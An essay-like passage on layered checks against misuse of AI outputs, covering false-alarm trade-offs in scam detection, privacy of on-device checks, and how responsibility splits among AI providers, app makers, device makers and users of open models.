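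The response to a flag can depend on how strong the evidence is, which makes false alarms less harmful. A weak signal might lead the app to display a link as plain text, so the user has to spend a few seconds copying it. Blocking an account would require much stronger evidence.

Later checks can sometimes avoid false alarms by running only where harm is more common. Suppose 100 of 100,000 phone calls are scams, and software catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other calls. Checking every call gives 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones. If all the scams are among the 5,000 calls from unfamiliar numbers, checking only those still gives 90 correct warnings but only 49 false ones. The same software gives fewer false warnings because the phone has information about the owner's contacts that the AI company lacks.

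### Privacy when checks run on personal devices

To judge whether a message is a scam, a phone's software may have to read private information, such as the conversation and the owner's contacts. As with Google's call warnings, doing this on the phone limits the intrusion but doesn't remove it, especially for the other person in the conversation.

A strictly offline check also makes it harder to notice a scam campaign. A thousand phones could each block the same scam without anyone learning that it was widespread. With the owner's permission, each phone could report the scammer's number or web address but not the conversation. Even a short report can reveal something private, though, if it shows that the phone flagged a page about debt or self-harm.

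A check that warns the phone's owner is easier to justify than one that reports the owner to somebody else, because the owner can inspect the warning, ignore it or turn the check off. If the owner couldn't turn it off, a company or government could later expand the check from scams to lawful material it dislikes, and the owner would have no easy way to object.

This is another reason to restrain malicious users mainly at the AI company and to protect recipients on their own devices. The AI company already processes the request and the answer, so a check there exposes less additional information. The company should still limit how long it keeps records of these exchanges, because many honest users ask chatbots about things they wouldn't tell their families.

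### Who should carry the duty

The main candidates for checking an output's later path are the AI provider, the app maker and the device maker. A sensible starting point is that whoever makes an output change form or trigger an action automatically should check or limit that step.

An AI provider should check the pictures and speech its models produce, as well as the text. It can see the request, the account history and the model's internal activity, so it is best placed to stop a user who repeatedly asks for harmful material. It can't reasonably be responsible for every sentence that someone later copies onto a poster.

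Costa and colleagues point out that a model can only request a tool call, and the application decides whether to carry it out. The app maker also usually decides whether to display images, make links clickable or send an answer to another agent. It should set the limits and maintain the labels, because the AI provider may not know which tools the app contains.

Device makers and messaging companies should take responsibility for the actions their own software adds, such as opening a scanned address or fetching a link preview. An app maker can't protect Maria from link previews if the messaging service doesn't let it turn them off.

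One objection is that many app makers are tiny, and someone building a booking assistant for a dental practice may never have heard of link previews. AI providers and messaging companies could help by turning off automatic image loading and link previews unless a developer chooses to allow them. That would cause some inconvenience, but far less than expecting every small developer to discover each risk independently.

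Splitting the duty also lets each company assume that another will catch the problem. Providers could reduce this risk by telling developers which forms they check and giving separate detection and false alarm rates for each. A single overall rate would hide the picture problem in the opening example. Publishing detailed results might help attackers find the weakest form, so a provider could share the most sensitive figures privately. But if a provider says only that its outputs are "checked", developers can't tell what else they need to check.

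Open models complicate the division of duties because anyone can run one without a provider's exit check. A business that puts an open model in an app can take on the provider's duties as well as its own. If someone runs the model at home and prints the parcel notice, no provider or app maker can stop them. The last useful check may then be a neighbour who knows that the courier doesn't charge a release fee.
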